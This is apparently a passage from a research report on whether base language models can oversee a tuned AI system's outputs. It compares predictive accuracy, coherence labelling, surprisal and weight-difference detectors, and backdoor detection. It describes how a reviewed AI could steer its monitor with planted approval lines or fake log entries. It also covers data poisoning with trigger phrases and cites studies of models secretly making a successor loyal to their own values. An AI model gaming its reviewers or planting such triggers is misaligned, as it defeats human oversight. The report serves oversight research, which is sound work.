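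Part of this contrast arises because the benchmark builds each population forecast from single predictions about individuals. Suppose a model's only information is that each resident has a 60% chance of calling a letter fair. If it answers "fair" for everyone, it will be right 60% of the time but forecast a unanimous population. If it answers "fair" for a random 60% of residents, it will forecast the population correctly but be right for only 52% of individuals. An overseer who reads the model's probabilities instead of single answers avoids this trade-off.

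Neither Psych-201 nor the study of games includes the leading closed assistants. Their developers don't release base versions, and outsiders can't get all the probabilities these tests require. The two studies therefore estimate how much predictive accuracy a model loses in tuning. They don't show whether an open base model predicts people better than the best available assistant, and the council has to choose between those two. A much more capable assistant could lose some accuracy in tuning and still predict people better than the base model.

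The loss may apply to the strongest models too. In bargaining, the median difference between base and tuned models' correlations was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The gap in Psych-201 also grew with newer Qwen models. But tuning helped larger models more on SimBench, where they wrote out percentages, so the trend may depend on how researchers obtain the predictions. AI companies could test this directly by running their own base models on BehaviorBench, but outsiders can't. For now, the best evidence on predicting individuals in surveys favours the leading assistants.

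### Judging text against written criteria

An overseer may want a model to apply a written standard, such as whether a letter explains its reasons clearly, instead of predicting one person's verdict. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on this task. The texts were papers that a conference accepted or rejected, public comments that US agencies did or didn't answer, and stories that readers did or didn't vote for. Each model scored the texts on 24 written criteria, and a separate program used the scores to predict what people had decided.

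The researchers first checked that each judge could tell real text from nonsense. They pooled the words of two texts, shuffled them, and mixed the results in with real examples. A judge passed if a real text outscored a scrambled one at least 80% of the time. The tuned Gemma model passed on all three sets, scoring from 81% to nearly 100%. The base version failed on all three, scoring 75% on papers, 63% on stories, and 47%, about chance, on public comments.

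The base version of Llama did better on this check, passing for papers and stories and narrowly failing for comments. But it gave every text either 0 or 10, which is too crude for most uses. The tuned Llama was not much better, giving the same score in 67–95% of cases. Spangher and colleagues conclude that a base model "cannot execute a rubric judgment at these scales."

Poor instructions might have been to blame, so the researchers rewrote the criteria separately for each model, without using the real outcomes. The table shows how often the resulting predictions ranked a successful text above an unsuccessful one, where 50% is chance:

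| Judge, with instructions rewritten for it | Papers | Comments | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 56.8% | 59.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 66.8% | 65.3% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57.0% | 63.8% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.2% | 69.1% | 59.2% |

Tuned models did better in five of the six comparisons. The models were small, and larger base models might do better. The experiment also gave the criteria as instructions, the format least suited to a base model, so it is weak evidence of what a base model could do with a log of earlier verdicts.

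Written criteria had limits even for the best judge. For papers, a larger tuned model reached 69.4%, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the text and outcomes of earlier papers reached 77.7%. Averaging the recommendations of half of a paper's own reviewers would have reached 88.1%. If the council has enough past verdicts, training a model on them may work better than trying to write down everything the reviewers look for.

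### Labelling by internal coherence

Base models can judge text much better when they see many labelled examples. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) found that base models given only a carefully written prompt often did no better than guessing on three judgment tasks. The team then developed internal coherence maximization, a method in which a base model labels its own examples without any correct answers from people.

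The method searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others. For instance, the task might be to judge these four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a software test.

The score for a set of labels is

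α × (sum of the log probability of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50. Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and nor can claims 3 and 4. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each direction. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score |
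|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | 0 | −21 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.9 | 4 | −25 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | 0 | −241 |

The first set scores highest because a model that has seen honesty labelled as more harmless than lying will predict the same label for correct code over cheating. The second set scores almost as high because a model that sees only "true" will predict "true" again, so only the contradictions lower its score. The third set is consistent but reversed, and scores lower because it conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

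Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long with thousands of examples, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and asks the base model for the most probable label, with the examples labelled so far in the prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the best.
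4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, which helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. This becomes rarer as the search goes on.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to earlier examples so that it can correct mistakes.

The researchers then trained the base model on the finished labels. They compared the result with training the same model on labels from people or answer keys, and on labels from GPT-4o, a tuned assistant. The table shows accuracy on new examples:

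| Task | Answer key or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | The base model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a question truthful? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The base model's own labels were nearly as good as an answer key, and better than GPT-4o's labels on every task. On the chatbot replies they were also better than human labels, but each human label came from a single crowdworker, while the test used the majority vote of four people. When people tried to identify the blog posts, they were right only about 60% of the time, so the method brought out an ability in the model that human labellers lacked.

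Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, also tried the method on a larger scale. They used it with the base version of Claude Sonnet 4 to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't directly show which assistant people would prefer.

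The labels' accuracy doesn't fully explain why they work. When the researchers replaced them with labels that had the same number of errors, placed at random, performance was much worse. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better. If so, its mistakes probably follow a pattern, which is a concern for oversight because an AI system could exploit the same mistake repeatedly.

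The method fails if the model doesn't already have the relevant concept. The researchers invented a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than guessing. The method would also fail to predict a reviewer who returns letters for a private reason, such as a dislike of exclamation marks. The council could still use it to label letters as polite or rude, but would need that reviewer's past verdicts to predict new ones.

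*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. In this theory, the coherence of a set of labels is their joint probability, which is the probability of the first label, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A more probable set needs a shorter description, so searching for coherent labels favors simple explanations. What counts as simple depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so pretraining provides the missing supervision. Qiu and colleagues prove that the guarantee on accuracy is strongest when the model's starting probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the correct labels.

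The theory only partly covers internal coherence maximization, which predicts each label from all the others instead of only from the earlier ones. Two wrong labels can therefore each count as evidence for the other.

Coherence also can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because labels for "the council approved this discount" and "the reviewers would approve this discount" could be equally coherent. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check that the model interprets a concept as they intended. For the council, that would mean comparing some of the labels with the minutes of its meetings.

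## Whether a base model's surprise reveals bad outputs

The third proposed use is flagging outputs to which a base model assigns low probability. This seems to require less of the model than forecasting residents' answers or a reviewer's verdict, which requires information about those people. The method needs no examples of bad outputs, so in principle it could catch a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, but it works only if bad outputs tend to be improbable.

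### Two scores for one sentence

Suppose the city council's AI system writes "Residents over 65 pay half price" in a letter about parking permits, and there is no such discount. An overseer who has both a base model and its tuned version can score the sentence in two ways. The probabilities here are invented:

| Token | Base model's probability | Surprisal (nats) | Tuned model's probability | Log ratio |
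|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | +0.69 |
| over | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 65 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | +0.69 |
| pay | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | +0.69 |
| half | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0 |
| price | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 | +0.41 |
| Average | | 2.07 | | +0.41 |

The first score is the sentence's mean surprisal under the base model. It is 2.07 nats, close to the average of 2.0 for the council's ordinary letters, so the sentence would not stand out.

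For the second score, the overseer divides the tuned model's probability for each token by the base model's, takes the logarithm, and again averages over the tokens. The result is positive if the tuned model gave the sentence a higher probability than the base model did. An average of 0.41 means the tuned model typically gave each token about 1.5 times as much probability as the base model did.

Suppose another letter contains the true sentence "Otters have closed Quag Lane", which averages 5.8 nats under the base model and 5.7 under the tuned one. Mean surprisal would flag this sentence and pass the one about the discount. The log ratio for the otter sentence is only 0.1, because it is almost equally improbable under both models. But neither score can reveal that the council hadn't approved the discount, because the models would be given the same words if it had.

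The overseer could put the council's minutes in the prompt, so that an offer missing from them becomes less expected. The score would then be a rough check of consistency with the minutes, but a false note in the minutes would make the offer more expected.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, explain what the log ratio measures. They start from the formula for the ideal model under reward training with a KL penalty, and rearrange it to give the reward:

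r(x) = β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z

If tuning followed the formula, the log ratio recovers the reward that tuning gave a text, up to a scale and a constant. A high score means that training favoured the text, so a false discount would score well if raters liked discounts and couldn't tell which were false.

A low score marks text that tuning made less likely, which could include insults or dangerous instructions. This looks more promising for oversight, but tuning also makes most ordinary human writing less likely. Liu and colleagues score texts without their prompts, so Z is the same for every text. If an overseer includes the prompts, Z varies with the prompt, so scores are strictly comparable only between answers to the same prompt.

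### Assistant text is unusually predictable

Most of the evidence on these scores comes from attempts to detect machine-written text. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) compared answers written by people with answers from ChatGPT and a tuned Mistral model. They measured the perplexity of the answers under five small base models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. The median perplexity of the AI answers was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of the human answers, or about 0.8 to 1.4 nats less surprisal per token.

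Detector performance is usually reported as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five base models scored between 0.89 and 0.93 when low perplexity was treated as the sign of machine-written text. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, scored 0.91 on both sets of answers. GPT-4o-mini, a tuned assistant, scored 0.85 on one set and 0.91 on the other when asked to judge a sample of the texts against a list of telltale features. So a small base model's probabilities can match a tuned assistant's judgments on this task. A classifier trained on labelled examples did better than both, scoring 0.999 on new texts of the kind it had trained on.

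Surprisal depends on what a text is about as well as on who wrote it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The response was more surprising than the average human text, though anyone who had seen the request would have found it quite predictable.

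The Binoculars detector corrects for the effect of a strange subject on surprisal by using two closely related models, Falcon 7B and its tuned version. It divides the text's surprisal by the surprisal that one model's predictions would have for the other at the same points. A strange subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low for machine-written text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below 0.901, the threshold under which Binoculars classifies text as machine-written. Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones.

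The detector can misjudge who wrote a text because it scores how surprising the text is to language models. The United States Constitution scored 0.76, which classified it as machine-written, because language models have memorised it. Strings of random tokens scored about 1.35, further into the human range than most human writing.

The log ratio usually does better still. With a pair of Llama models, Liu and colleagues' score averaged 92 out of 100 across a benchmark's tasks, compared with 88 for Binoculars and 77 for the tuned model's surprisal alone. With a pair of Gemma models, though, it averaged 77, compared with 78 for Binoculars.

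*Once a Response, Always a Response* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces EchoPrompt, which adds a fixed introduction before the text when the tuned model scores it. The introduction describes the text as the model's own response to a user's request. The base model scores the text without the introduction. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, EchoPrompt detected 82% of machine-written ones, compared with 73% for the plain log ratio.

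Two of EchoPrompt's weaker results matter for oversight. Its AUROC fell to 0.83 on text from models such as GPT-2 that continue documents instead of answering users, which suggests that the score depends more on an assistant's style than on machine authorship in general. It also did worse on short texts, with an AUROC, averaged over three pairs of Llama models, of 0.76 for texts of up to 40 words and 0.99 for texts of 321–360 words. A false offer may take up only one sentence of a letter, and the overseer needs to score that sentence separately, so it would have little text to work with.

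The kind of writing makes a large difference too. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, tested Binoculars in 16 settings, and its AUROC ranged from 0.97 on Yelp reviews to 0.49 on one of four writing tasks. They got better results by training simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. The classifiers needed only 10 to 100 labelled examples, but using surprisal was supposed to remove the need for any.

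The council already knows that an AI system wrote its letters, so it doesn't need detectors to establish that. It can still use them to learn where AI outputs usually fall on the scale. A competent assistant writes predictable prose whether or not the content is true, so a fluent lie scores like an ordinary output, while the capybara and the otters stand out. High surprisal is therefore better suited to catching breakdowns, such as a letter that turns into gibberish, than to catching lies.

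### Teaching the model what is normal

General web text is a poor guide to what is normal for one organisation. An alternative is to train a model on the organisation's own records and use that model to measure surprise. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studied a detector of this kind, which identifies employees who misuse their access to company systems.

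The data were simulated logs with scripted incidents. Each day of a worker's activity became a short text, which began with a profile of the worker and went on to list what they did. Angdembay fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the days of workers with no recorded misuse, then scored other workers' days by mean surprisal. The AUROC here is the chance that a day of misuse scores higher than a normal day of the same worker:

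| Tokens counted in the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.523 |
| Activity only | 0.851 |

The model's predictions were identical in all three rows. Leaving the profile out of the average removed surprise unrelated to misuse, which improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. The council could likewise benefit from leaving names, addresses and reference numbers out of its average.

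Angdembay also compared the detector with the same model before fine-tuning, which the study calls "base" in the looser sense. The test placed one worker's activity under another worker's profile. The fine-tuned model's surprisal for the activity rose by 0.15 nats per token, while the original model's hardly changed. Fine-tuning had therefore taught the model to expect different behaviour from different kinds of worker. This could help a detector, because copying hundreds of files may be routine in one job and alarming in another. It also means that a flag depends partly on who the worker is. The test does not show which model catches more misuse.

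*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses a similar likelihood ratio, comparing a text's probability under a fine-tuned model with its probability under the original pretrained model. It reports that this ratio is surprisingly good at identifying text from outside the fine-tuning domain. The council could fine-tune a base model on letters that reviewers had checked thoroughly, then look for new letters that the fine-tuned model rated less probable than the original did. Mentions of otters would cause fewer false alarms, since both models give them low probability. The check might still miss the false discount, because approved letters contain genuine discounts.

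### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns in the AI system's own activations instead of in its text. Researchers hope that when a model does something abnormal, its activations will be unusual even if its output looks fine.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this at the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it named one like "Bob". Most of the detectors saw only easy questions with Alice-like names, and learned what the model's activations looked like on those. They then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder questions with new names. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for four of the ten tasks:

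| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection was generally good on arithmetic and often near chance elsewhere. Some of the failures had causes other than the detectors. On a few tasks, Llama never learned to treat Bob differently, so there was nothing to detect. On the population questions, the balance of correct answers shifted sharply between the easy and hard sets. Neither problem explains the result on positive and negative texts, where both models had learned the faulty behaviour.

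The successes are also less useful than they look. Johnston and colleagues separated the questions on which Alice and Bob would agree from those on which they would differ. One standard detector on Mistral scored 0.83 on the first group and 0.79 on the second. It detected the model's switch to Bob's way of answering, whether or not this made the answer wrong. An overseer would want to know about such a switch, but would also have to read many correct answers that the detector flagged.

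### Comparing weights

An overseer who has the base model can also compare its weights with the tuned model's, which shows directly what later training changed. WeightWatch, a method from Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, uses the difference as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's in two of the matrices in each layer.
2. Find the 20 directions in which each matrix changed most, using singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into its main components.
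3. As the tuned model runs, measure how closely its activations at each token line up with each direction.
4. Keep the highest and lowest values seen so far, and flag any input that falls outside this range.

The researchers tested WeightWatch on models with backdoors, which are hidden trigger phrases that switch off a model's safeguards and are planted through poisoned training data. In eight of nine setups, WeightWatch flagged 93–100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with fewer than 1% false alarms. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The researchers think the rate was lower because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range.

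WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts on each of five of these models, and two other methods did much worse. The first measures how far the tuned model's activations differ from the base model's on the same input. With a 2% false alarm rate, it caught 97% of triggered prompts on one model and 12% on another. The second, BEAT, works without access to the model's internals and caught between 0.3% and 32%.

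The method suits backdoors because training a backdoor into a model adds one distinct, unusual behaviour. Results were more mixed on models that developers had trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter or hazardous biology. WeightWatch flagged between 36% and 95% of responses to questions about the forgotten material.

When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to ordinary assistants, the directions corresponded to behaviors such as refusing requests, using emoji and solving mathematics step by step. A change in the weights shows what tuning altered, and most of that is intended. Neither this method nor the log ratio can detect a fault that tuning left untouched. If the base model already tended to invent discounts and the tuned model still did, the subtraction would remove the evidence.

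WeightWatch uses the base model as a point of reference and does not use its predictions. None of these studies compares a base model with its tuned version as a monitor of harmful or mistaken AI outputs, so the claim that base models are better at detecting bad outputs is a hypothesis. The detectors of machine-written text identify authorship, the insider-threat study concerns misconduct by people, and the tests on quirky and backdoored models examine the internals of the system being monitored.

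This would not be difficult to test. Researchers could collect outputs from one AI system, have experts identify the bad ones, and score every output by the base model's surprisal, the tuned model's surprisal and the log ratio. They should also ask a tuned assistant whether each output is acceptable, since an overseer would otherwise do that.

### Why most flags would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when bad outputs are rare. Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs, 100 of them bad, and a detector flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the rest. It flags 90 bad outputs and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is right. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a great deal, if the detector can still catch 90% of the bad outputs:

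| False-alarm rate | Bad outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

A base model's surprise usually can't identify most bad outputs while keeping false alarms rare. If the scores of good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with the insider-threat study's AUROC of 0.85 catches only about 20% of bad cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 1% of them at a rate of 0.01%. Hans and colleagues object to judging detectors by AUROC because they found that it often had little relation to how many texts a detector caught when false alarms had to stay below 1%.

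WeightWatch's false-alarm rate falls as it processes more inputs. After *n* harmless inputs, the next one has about a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum in any given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this formula guarantees a rate of at most 1% only after about 256,000 inputs, and 0.01% after 25.6 million, though the actual rate may be much lower.

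Scoring each sentence separately creates more chances for error. If each harmless sentence has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, a harmless letter of 15 sentences has a 14% chance of raising at least one.

A detector can be worth using even if 99 of every 100 outputs it flags are harmless. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, reviewers who read all 10,089 flagged outputs would find 90 bad ones, compared with about one if they read the same number at random. Keeping only the outputs that a second detector with the same error rates also flagged could leave 81 bad and 100 harmless, if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. That condition is hard to meet. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors using the same activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and that combining two different kinds of detector brought no improvement. Two surprisal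 scores would probably also share mistakes, such as flagging the otters.

The 90% detection rate is the least certain number in the calculation. If the bad outputs are fluent and the harmless ones are occasionally odd, a surprisal detector could flag a smaller share of the bad outputs than of the harmless ones, and reviewers would do better to read at random. The overseer might not notice, because checking a sample of unflagged outputs reveals little when bad ones are so rare. If the detector had missed 50 of the 100 bad outputs, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged ones would have about a 60% chance of containing none of them. The council could learn more by adding letters with known errors to the stream and counting how many the detector flags, though this would test only the kinds of error included.

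## Risks of putting an unfiltered model in an oversight pipeline

A base model can cause harm in an oversight pipeline even if its forecasts are usually accurate. Its developers haven't trained it to refuse dangerous requests, stay civil, or tell instructions apart from other text. Anyone who can put text in its prompt, or on the web pages it learned from, may be able to influence its output.

### Reviewed text that steers the verdict

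A base model predicts how a document continues, and the letter under review is part of that document. Without a chat template, only the layout shows where the letter stops and the review log resumes.

Suppose the city council's AI system ends a letter with "Checked by the legal team, no changes needed", but the legal team never checked it. Without that line, the model gives "returned" a probability of 0.65, so the odds of approval are 0.35 to 0.65, or 0.54. If such lines are five times as common in letters that reviewers approve as in letters they return, adding the line raises the odds to 2.7 and lowers the probability of "returned" to 0.27. This change is appropriate for an honest letter, but an AI system that has learned that the line helps get letters approved could add it to every letter.

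A cruder attack would imitate the log. The letter could include several invented entries, each ending in "Decision: approved". These would mislead the model about the reviewer's habits.

An honest prompt can also fail in two ways, according to Hubinger and colleagues. The model may treat the text as the start of a longer prompt and predict the rest of it, or it may continue the text as fiction because of an inconsistency. They expect developers to fix the first problem because it makes a model useless for most purposes. The usual fix is tuning, which doesn't help someone who wants an untuned model.

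Tuned assistants can also follow instructions hidden in a document, so avoiding base models wouldn't remove this risk. The council could strip out labels and line breaks that resemble the log, then repeat the forecast with each sentence of the letter removed in turn. If removing one reassuring sentence changes the forecast a lot, a person should read the letter.

### Abusive and dangerous text

People write threats, slurs and instructions for making weapons, and a model learns during pretraining to predict them where they are likely to appear. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the documentation for a base model with 398 billion parameters, warns that the model "may exhibit raw or unstable behaviors typical of unaligned models". In merging experiments by Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, toxicity rose with the base model's share of the merge.

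The risk arises when an overseer samples longer answers, such as residents' complaints or a reviewer's reasons, and shows them to staff or passes them to another program. An overseer who reads only the probabilities of "fair" and "unfair" never generates such text.

Filtering out abusive answers can bias the forecast. Suppose 40 of 100 simulated residents object to a letter, 10 of them abusively. If a filter discards those 10 answers, 30 of the remaining 90 residents object, and the forecast falls from 40% to 33%. The overseer should record whether each resident objects before hiding the offensive wording.

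### Guessing who is writing

Identifying the author of a passage helps a model predict the next words, so pretraining rewards it for picking up clues about the author. Some early users of GPT-4's base model reported that it identified them from unpublished drafts. This ability may help the council's model learn one reviewer's habits from the log, but it could also reveal who wrote an anonymous complaint.

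The model may also predict that the author is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues had text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, write an article about the future of AI. Its answer to who had written the article was "an AI writer" when the question came after the article and "Sophia" when it came before. The model had been through some tuning, which may have encouraged the first answer.

In an oversight pipeline, AI systems write the text that the overseer reviews. If a base model recognises the text as AI-written, it might predict an AI's verdict instead of a person's, because AI-written text can suggest that the review log is automated too. Naming the reviewer and including their real reasons in the log should make this less likely.

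If the model infers that it wrote the text in its prompt, its predictions could become arbitrary, because any continuation it produces correctly predicts its own output. Feeding a model's output back into its prompt makes this inference more likely. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this could happen but don't measure how often it does.

### Questions about the future

If the council asks a base model how residents will feel next year, once the night bus is running, the model may instead predict what someone writing today would imagine. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and they treat it as weak evidence. They suggest labelling training documents with their dates and web addresses, so that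 a prompt can specify a future date more convincingly.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" mainly warns about models that predict the future, because future text may come from AI systems that want to manipulate its readers. The paper compares this to chess. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a prompt that claims to introduce a complete solution to AI alignment may lead the model to predict what a powerful AI would write.

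Bayes' rule shows when this becomes likely. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to a hostile superintelligent AI already existing, and *q* the probability that people would produce the text described in the prompt. If such an AI would certainly arrange for the text to exist, the probability that it did so is

p / (p + (1 − p) q)

With *p* at an invented 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| What the prompt describes | *q* | Probability that the AI is behind it |
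|---|---|---|
| An ordinary review of a council letter | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| A surprising research breakthrough | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| A complete solution to AI alignment within a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

A model that predicts what a hostile AI would say can be dangerous without being superintelligent or having seen text by such an AI. A person doing their best to write the same kind of text would also be a dangerous adviser.

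Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies and find a weakness in each:

- The prompt could describe a world where a disaster has stopped AI development. This lowers the chance that someone builds a hostile AI later, but not the chance that one already exists.
- Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data. Some would probably slip through, and an AI could persuade people to write what it wants.
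- Overseers could split a large task into many short predictions that people could plausibly make. If each prediction independently has a one-in-a-million chance of imitating a hostile AI, a million of them would include one on average.
- Overseers could ask only for work that people could plausibly produce. This is safer, but it gives up the superhuman results that make powerful predictors attractive.

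Most oversight meets the last condition, because the model predicts how ordinary people would react. The exception is when the output under review is extraordinary. If an AI system submits a brilliant research plan, the plan is evidence that powerful AI exists, so the model may predict that an AI wrote the reviews too. Restricting the forecast to "approved" or "returned" leaves the AI reviewer that the model imitates little room for manipulation, but that reviewer could still approve a dangerous plan.

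### What a model has read about AI and its users

Training data about AI affects how a model expects an AI to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four base models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, whose training data differed mainly in its content about AI. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a high-stakes situation and offered two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. One question was whether the model would secretly make its successor loyal to its own values.

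Two of the models also saw synthetic documents about AI systems in such situations, which made up about 1% of their training data. These documents covered only some of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

| Training data | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
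| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the first model's 45% is weak evidence that it had learned to predict bad behaviour. The effect of adding documents about aligned AI is much clearer. Documents added near the end of training changed the base models most, so a late change to the data that takes fairly few resources can alter how a model predicts an AI will behave.

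Using a tuned model wouldn't avoid the problem. After the same tuning, and when prompted to behave well, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. However, the models were small, the researchers trained only one of each kind, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

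Training data may also portray some kinds of AI as better behaved than others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that writing about superintelligence focuses on misalignment, while examples of current chatbots mostly show them behaving well. According to the paper, the evidence from current systems will probably dominate if progress remains gradual.

Training text about people can also affect how a model judges them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic articles, reports and forum threads about people who use chatbots. Each copy's documents described similar tasks but gave the users different motives. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. Qwen3-32B is already tuned, although the paper calls it a "base model"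 in places, so the result may not carry over exactly to true base models.

Kumar and colleagues also had the models play a game in which they could send up to $10 to a partner. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner could return some of it. In one version, the partner was a chatbot user with a record of ten fair exchanges. The copy that had read about exploitative users sent $3.70, and the copy that had read about helpful users sent about $8.60. Yet both predicted a return of about $15 if they sent the full amount. Here the documents changed how the models acted much more than what they predicted. This supports using a model to make forecasts from records of real decisions, instead of letting it decide what to do.

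### Poisoned and contaminated data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by publishing documents that later enter its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

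The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Larger models trained on far more clean text, but this did not protect them. An attacker therefore needs to place a roughly fixed number of pages, not a fixed share of the web.

The council would easily notice a gibberish backdoor, because "approved" and "returned" would both become very improbable. A trigger that made the model predict "approved" would be much harder to spot, especially if the AI system under review could write the trigger into its letters. Souly and colleagues didn't test that attack, but they showed that poisoned documents could make a partly trained model switch from English to German, and that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

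Attackers can also poison tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. If it does, WeightWatch could miss it, because both the base model and the tuned one would contain it.

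A model can look better than it is if test questions or answers accidentally end up in its training data. Ettinger and colleagues found many test questions from standard benchmarks, including some complete test sets, while preparing Olmo 3's midtraining data. Removing them lowered scores on some benchmarks but not others. Similarly, a model trained on a survey's published results may appear to forecast them well, then do badly on a new question.

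### Whether "base" models are still untuned

Other base models besides Olmo 3 are also trained on instructions late in their training. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Yi-Lightning, whose final stage introduced some instruction tuning. Some of Olmo 3's reasoning traces came from two tuned models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Developers have a good reason to include such data, since adding instructions and reasoning in a test by Ettinger and colleagues raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

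*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) isolates the effect of instruction data. Its developers took one partly trained model and finished training it in two ways that differed only in whether 7% of the data consisted of instructions:

| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| HellaSwag (continuing everyday descriptions) | 63.2 | 57.8 |

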